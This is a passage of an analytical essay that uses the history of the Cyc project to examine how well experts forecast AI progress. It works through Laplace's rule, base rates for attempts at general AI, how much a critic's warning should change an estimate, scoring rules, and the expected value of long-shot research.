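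These forecasts are impressive because most of the scores changed a great deal in a year. But even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about the tests than those who expected it later, so we can't use one-year accuracy to decide whose long-range dates to believe.

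AI progress was still surprising experts in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel conducted between April 20 and May 11. The survey asked how long a software task the best AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, the testing organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The increase over the record was already 84 percent of what the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

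The same experts gave 2050 as the median date for general AI, assuming it comes this century. They defined it as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Strictly speaking, they were predicting when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that did not make this distinction clear, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

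Experts also disagree about more specific achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent.

Forecasters from the 1950s to the 1970s mostly predicted AI advances too early, as Lenat did later, but since 2022 forecasters have more often predicted them too late, at least for AI's performance on tests. The comparison is imperfect because the early forecasts were mainly about human-level AI decades ahead, while most of the recent ones were about test scores within a few years. Still, someone who had learned from the 1960s to add years to every AI forecast would have made worse predictions in 2022. An observer in 1984 had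 only the early failures to learn from, and would have been right to add years to Lenat's dates.

### Which method will work

A predicted date can be wrong even when the method is right, so correcting Lenat's dates would not have told anyone whether hand-coding would work. Very little of the forecasting record helps with that question. Armstrong and Sotala left the study of plans for building AI to later papers. Surveys and tournaments have mostly been about what machines will do and when. Nobody appears to have collected and scored a large set of old judgments about which approach to AI would succeed.

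Müller and Bostrom came closest with one survey question about which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. People could choose as many as they liked from a list.

| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) | 42.0% |
| Methods learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
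| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

By 2013, neural networks had nearly twice as much support as logic. But by then Cyc was almost thirty years old, and Hinton's network had just won the main test of object recognition. The approach behind today's language models combines neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. More than a third of respondents chose each of these, but the percentages don't show how many chose all three. Cognitive science, the most popular answer, contributed much less to that approach.

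Müller and Bostrom also looked for a connection between the methods people favored and the dates they gave for human-level AI, and found none worth reporting. This is a good reason to treat forecasts of when it will arrive separately from forecasts of how.

Old judgments about methods are also hard to score fairly. Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 paper for his study and thought it was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that it would have persuaded him at the time, but said he could never know how it would have read to someone who didn't know what happened in AI over the next fifty years.

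Newer experiments avoid this problem by asking people to choose between ideas before they know the results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The winner of each pair was the idea that did better on most of the tests in the original paper. They recruited 25 researchers and gave them 45 difficult pairs from their own areas of language research. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it.

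The majority chose the winner in 22 of the 45 cases (48.9 percent), about as often as a coin toss would. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best performer on each topic, accuracy rose to 60 percent, but they picked these people after seeing the scores. Individual judges agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared sense of quality, because a judge's own vote counts toward the majority, and five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69 percent of the time.

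With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. But the results were partly predictable. Wen and colleagues trained the language model GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The model then chose correctly in 64.4 percent of the 45 cases and in 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585, compared with about half before the training. It also got 63.6 percent right on a set of unpublished ideas, so its accuracy did not come only from memorized results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a small model reached 77.1 percent after similar training on a collection of 11,488 pairs. Past results evidently contain patterns that the experts did not use, at least in nine minutes.

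Choosing between Cyc and neural networks in 1984 was different from choosing between two ideas in the same paper, which are usually variations on one approach and can be tested quickly. Broad approaches to AI differ much more, which might make the choice easier, and a critic could spend years on it. But the results take decades, and there have been only a handful of such contests, so nobody could have studied 6,000 earlier examples.

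Researchers also disagree about which ideas are worth trying. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a language model. At first, two researchers' preferences between two proposals matched only about 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held judgments. Keeping only proposals with clearly different ratings raised it to 77 percent, on a final set of 92 pairs. The best AI model matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of these pairs.

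The 77 percent measures agreement on the easier cases and does not show that the preferred proposals would have worked better. A researcher in the 1970s who dismissed neural networks would have scored well by the same measure.

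## What the cases share and the base rate they imply

None of the main critics of hand-coded knowledge passes all four tests of foresight. In the table, a prediction is early if the critic made it before the approach had clearly missed its targets, and discriminating if the critic would not have said the same of the learning systems that later succeeded.

| Critic | Target | Early | Specific | Right reason | Discriminating |
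|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Automatic translation | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Symbolic AI | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Pierce, 1969 | Speech recognition | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Lighthill, 1973 | Most of AI | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Chandrasekaran, 1984 | Ever larger expert systems | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown |
| Unger, 1987 | The Fifth Generation | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown |
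| Drew McDermott, 1987 | Common sense written in logic | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Unknown |
| Moravec, 1988 | Common sense without learning from the world | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Dreyfus, 1992 | Cyc and symbolic AI | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Pratt, 1994 | Cyc | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Cyc | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009 | Hand-written descriptions of concepts | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

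These scores are judgments, and a reasonable reader might change several by one grade. Pratt's last score depends on what he recommended instead of Cyc. Stanford Magazine reported in 2002 that he wanted researchers to improve computers' ability to reason rather than fill them with knowledge. Language models first succeeded by absorbing far more knowledge than Cyc held, so his advice would have steered people away from language models as well as Cyc.

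The early critics did worst on discrimination. Moravec came closest to passing, but the only clear pass was in 2009, when learned systems had already overtaken hand-coded ones in speech and translation.

### Easy problems first

In most of the cases, researchers solved the easy problems first and then used their early pace to estimate the remaining work. Bar-Hillel blamed this for the optimism about machine translation. He compared it to the "80% fallacy", the belief that once 80 percent of a job is done, the rest will take only a quarter of the effort already spent. XCON's author made a milder version of this mistake when he overestimated how complete his prototype was.

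Early results also attracted money before anyone knew how hard the rest would be. Worldwide spending on machine translation rose from little more than $10,000 in 1952, when the equivalent of about three people worked on it full-time, to $3 million in 1958.

Another common feature is that the work of writing down knowledge never became much cheaper, whether for expert systems, Cyc or Project Halo.

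But the cases ended very differently. Budget cuts stopped much of the work on American machine translation and British AI, the Fifth Generation project never tried to fill an enormous knowledge base, and XCON did what DEC wanted. Only Cyc spent decades testing whether enough hand-written common sense would lead to general intelligence. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, said in 2002 that he knew of nobody else trying to master all of common sense.

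A single case does not give a base rate, so an observer would have needed a wider reference class.

### Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule turns a short record into a probability. If there have been *n* attempts and *s* of them succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule assumes that, before the first attempt, every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely. A success rate of *p* makes *n* failures in a row (1 − *p*)ⁿ likely, so after *n* failures each possible rate gets that much weight. The weighted average of *p* is then

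∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Ten failures give the next attempt a chance of 1/12, or 8.3 percent, and 45 failures give it 1/47, or 2.1 percent.

With no attempts at all, the rule gives 50 percent, which is much too high for a machine that nobody knows how to build. Another common formula, (*s* + ½) / (*n* + 1), initially gives more weight to success rates near 0 and 1. It gives 4.5 percent after ten failures and 1.1 percent after 45, about half what the rule gives. Both formulas are too rough for the decimals to matter.

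### Counting the routes to general AI

The most obvious reference class for Cyc is the set of projects that aimed at general AI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active ones. An update, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), found 72, including Cyc, DeepMind and OpenAI. It also raised the 2017 count from 45 to 70, partly through searches of a company database and a code-sharing website. Laplace's rule would give a 2.1 percent chance of success after 45 failures but 1.4 percent after 70, so the estimate depends on how hard someone looks for obscure projects.

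The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The surveys covered active projects, so counting them as failures is premature. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 13 had stopped by 2020. If only those 13 count, the rule gives 6.7 percent. Some of the 13 had not failed a test of their ideas. Their leaders had retired or moved to other jobs or, in one case, Microsoft had bought the company.

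At that rate, half of a group of projects would stop within about ten years, so an observer would have to wait many years to collect a long list of finished attempts.

Designs for a whole mind, known as cognitive architectures, are a larger class. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated the total at around 300. They studied 84 that had working software, at least one practical use and several published papers, and 49 of these were still active. Counting the 35 inactive ones as failures would give the next design a 2.7 percent chance of success, and counting all 300 would give it 0.3 percent. But few were explicitly meant to achieve general AI, and some had modest purposes, such as inspecting surfaces or composing music.

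It isn't clear that Cyc belongs in either class. Kotseruba and Tsotsos wrote that no claims about general intelligence were made for it, but Fitzgerald and colleagues listed it as an active project to build general intelligence. Lenat's forecasts of machines that would do original research support including Cyc.

Both surveys left out most research on deep learning, the large neural networks behind today's best systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues included only the deep-learning projects that explicitly aimed at general AI, because there were too many others to review individually. Kotseruba and Tsotsos thought the techniques mainly solved practical problems and did not form a unified model of intelligence. These decisions were sensible at the time, but anyone who calculated a base rate from the surveys would have left out much of the approach that worked.

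### Contests and large projects

A second reference class is contests between hand-written knowledge and other methods on the same task. Of the eight contests in the earlier table of fields, hand-written knowledge had lost one by 1984, four by 1995 and five by 2008.

That table contains only fields in which hand-written rules eventually lost. If the observer of 2008 had also counted five fields where they were still winning, such as tax software and compilers, the record would have been five wins out of ten. Laplace's rule would then have given hand-written rules a 50 percent chance in the next field, up from 14 percent. But a careful observer might have left those five fields out and kept the estimate for Cyc at 14 percent, because common sense, unlike tax law, has no rulebook to copy.

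Large, ambitious research projects of every kind form a third class. By 1984 the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and DARPA's speech program had reached their goals. American machine translation, fusion power and the "war on cancer" that President Nixon began in 1971 had not reached theirs. By 1995 the Fifth Generation and the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was supposed to protect the United States from nuclear missiles, had also disappointed. The Human Genome Project succeeded in 2003.

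The next table applies Laplace's rule to all three classes. The first row assumes an observer in 1984 could list about ten failed routes to general AI, among them Newell and Simon's problem solvers, perceptrons and EURISKO. The figure of 30 for 1995 is a guess based on the many symbolic architectures that researchers started between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s. The figure of 45 for 2008 comes from Baum's later count.

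| Reference class | 1984 | 1995 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to general AI | 0 of 10 succeeded: 8.3% | 0 of 30: 3.1% | 0 of 45: 2.1% |
| Hand-writing against other methods | 0 of 1: 33% | 0 of 4: 17% | 0 of 5: 14% |
| Large research projects | 3 of 6: 50% | 3 of 8: 40% | 4 of 9: 45% |

The rows differ so much because they measure different outcomes: the first, reaching general AI; the second, beating a rival at one task; and the third, a project meeting its own goals. The third row is the least reliable because it comes from a short list of famous projects, and someone else's list would give a different number. Its main use is to show what the successes had in common. Apollo and the genome project mostly scaled up methods that already worked, whereas fusion and cancer researchers were still looking for methods that did. Lenat thought the methods for Cyc existed, so anyone who believed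 him could have compared Cyc with Apollo and felt quite hopeful.

The first row is the best guide for someone in 1984 who wanted to know whether Cyc would lead to general AI. Some people in the field already had a rough sense of what it shows. At the 1984 panel, McDermott and colleagues discussed a deep unease among AI researchers with more than about four years in the field, who, unlike the newcomers, had seen earlier enthusiasms end badly.

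### What a critic's warning adds

Suppose the base rate gives an approach a 5 percent chance of success, and a critic predicts it will fail. How much that prediction should lower the estimate depends on how selective the critic is. Nobody has measured this for real AI critics, so the rates in this table are illustrative.

| | Habitual skeptic | Discriminating skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts failure for approaches that will fail | 95% | 90% |
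| Predicts failure for approaches that will succeed | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of success after a warning | 4.2% | 1.7% |
| Chance of success if the critic gives no warning | 17% | 27% |

For the habitual skeptic, the calculation is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 4.2 percent.

This warning barely changes the estimate, although the skeptic warns against 95 percent of the approaches that fail. The discriminating skeptic warns against slightly fewer of them, but is much more useful because each warning triples the estimated odds of failure. If a second such skeptic independently gave the same warning, the estimated chance of success would fall to 0.6 percent.

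Most of the critics in the first table seem closer to the habitual skeptic, as was Lenat when he judged other people's methods. He wrote in 1995 that he and his colleagues had taken on Cyc reluctantly, after it became clear that machine learning and language understanding "would probably never scale up". He was right about most of the learning programs of the early 1980s, but he also dismissed the one approach that later did scale up.

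The last row of the table matters because a habitual skeptic warns against nearly everything, so the absence of a warning is more informative than a warning. By this reasoning, people should have paid more attention to Dreyfus's 1992 remark that neural networks had "a great advantage" than to his confidence that Cyc would fail. He didn't expect networks to succeed either, but he was noticeably less sure that they would fail.

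These calculations treat a critic as only saying yes or no. A critic who gives reasons can be more useful, because other people can check the reasons. Suppose, again for illustration, that there was a 20 percent chance Cyc would show no acceleration by 1995 if it was eventually going to take off, and a 90 percent chance if it was not. Seeing no acceleration would then lower a 5 percent chance of success to 1.2 percent, a bigger change than either skeptic's verdict produces.

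### Points for being right

Scoring the critics' forecasts is another way to measure what they added. A logarithmic score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and each halving of that probability lowers the score by one point.

| Forecaster | Chance of failure given | Score if the approach fails | Score if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
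| Uses only the base rate | 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 |
| Confident critic | 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 |
| Mild doubter | 80% | −0.32 | −2.32 |

When the approach fails, the confident critic scores only 0.06 points better than the base rate, and even complete certainty would have gained 0.07. When the approach succeeds, the critic scores 2.32 points worse, which cancels the gains from 39 correct predictions of failure. Someone who always gives failure a 99 percent chance therefore outscores the base rate only if fewer than about one approach in forty succeeds.

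So a critic could earn little credit for predicting that Cyc would fail, however forcefully they put it. A forecaster could have gained far more from neural networks. If today's systems count as a success, someone who gave neural networks a 20 percent chance in 2008 would have scored two points more than someone who gave them the 5 percent assumed in the table, even though both thought they would probably fail. That difference is more than thirty times what the confident critic gained from Cyc.

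The score is hard to apply to the real debates because so few people gave probabilities. It also doesn't measure the quality of their reasons, so Unger and Drew McDermott would receive the same score for the same probability, although McDermott's explanation was much better.

### The same base rate in 2010

Applying the method that correctly ruled out Cyc would also have ruled out neural networks, the approach that worked. In 2010 they were one more proposed route to general AI, and their chance of success, judged by the base rate for such routes, was about 2 percent, the same as Cyc's. An observer could use this base rate to doubt any particular project, but not to choose between two of them.

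The contests between hand-coded knowledge and other methods favored the other methods, and by 2008 most of the winners were methods that learned from data. That was a real reason to prefer neural networks to Cyc, but the evidence wasn't available in 1984.

A low chance for each project is also compatible with a good chance that one of them will succeed. Under Laplace's assumptions, after *n* failures in a row, the chance that the next *m* attempts will all fail too is

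(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 45 failures, the rule gives any one new project a 2.1 percent chance of success. The chance that another 45 projects will all fail is 46/91, or 51 percent, so the chance that at least one will succeed is 49 percent. It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude from 45 failures that general AI was hopeless.

Laplace's rule also assumes that the attempts are independent apart from their common success rate, but many of these were not. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and that Henry Markram had started both the Blue Brain project and the Human Brain Project, which shared a research strategy. If the 45 projects amounted to only ten separate ideas, the estimate would rise from 2.1 back to 8.3 percent. The largest project also had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest, but the count gives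 every project, including DeepMind, the same weight.

The base rate also depends on whether today's systems count as general AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues defined general AI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and current language models easily meet that definition. They don't yet meet the stricter definition in the 2026 expert survey, which compares AI with professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. On the strict definition, none of the 72 projects from 2020 has succeeded, and Laplace's rule gives a base rate of 1.4 percent. If OpenAI and DeepMind count as successes, it gives 4.1 percent.

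Even 4.1 percent would be much too low for a well-funded neural-network project today. The rule treats all the projects as interchangeable, so one team's success raises the estimated odds for a hand-coded knowledge base as much as for another neural network. A base rate is most useful before anyone knows which differences between the projects matter.

### Why a long shot can be worth trying

Lenat gave several estimates of Cyc's chances, and the low ones were close to the base rate. In a 2001 article by the journalist Clive Thompson, excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat recalled giving the project a 10 to 20 percent chance at the start. He had discussed it with Marvin Minsky and the computer scientist Alan Kay, and expected it to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars. In the profile *DOUG LENAT*, he says that a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically affecting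 how the world works is a rare opportunity that people should take.

If those recollections are accurate, Lenat would have agreed in 1984 with a critic who said that Cyc would probably fail. But he was more optimistic in the television documentary, and there was little sign in his published dates that he expected to fail.

His argument for trying was sound but incomplete. A project is worth its cost if the value of success times its probability exceeds that cost. The table shows how valuable success would have to be, using $50 million for "tens of millions" and Liu's estimate of $200 million for Cyc's eventual cost.

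| Cost | 2% chance | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.5 billion | $500 million | $250 million |
| $200 million | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

A payoff that comes only after twenty years has to be about 2.7 times as large if the money could otherwise have earned 5 percent a year. But general AI would probably be worth far more than any figure in the table. Three leading AI companies together had more revenue in 2025 alone than the largest figure in the table, although revenue is not profit.

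Such a calculation can justify almost any long shot if the prize is big enough, so it matters what else the same money and people could have done. According to the profile, some critics were indignant that anyone would attack the central problems of AI before working out the theory. Lenat thought they were waiting for a formula for intelligence that "you could put on a T-shirt", and that until they found one, his approach was the only way. Even a 2 percent chance might have been worth taking if there had been no alternative, but a few researchers were already working on statistical methods and neural networks, and $50 million would have paid for a great deal of their work.

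Lenat's sponsors also did not have to commit the whole sum in 1984. The original plan had milestones, and in 1990 Lenat and colleagues explained how and why the project might conclude in about five years. Cyc had used about 100 person-years of labor by 1995, roughly 5 percent of the eventual total, and 600 person-years and $60 million by 2002, according to Stanford Magazine. Most of the work therefore came after Cyc had missed its date for learning mostly by reading, when the odds were worse than at the start. The later spending was not necessarily foolish, because by then Cycorp was funded by customers who wanted particular applications and did not need Cyc to become generally intelligent.
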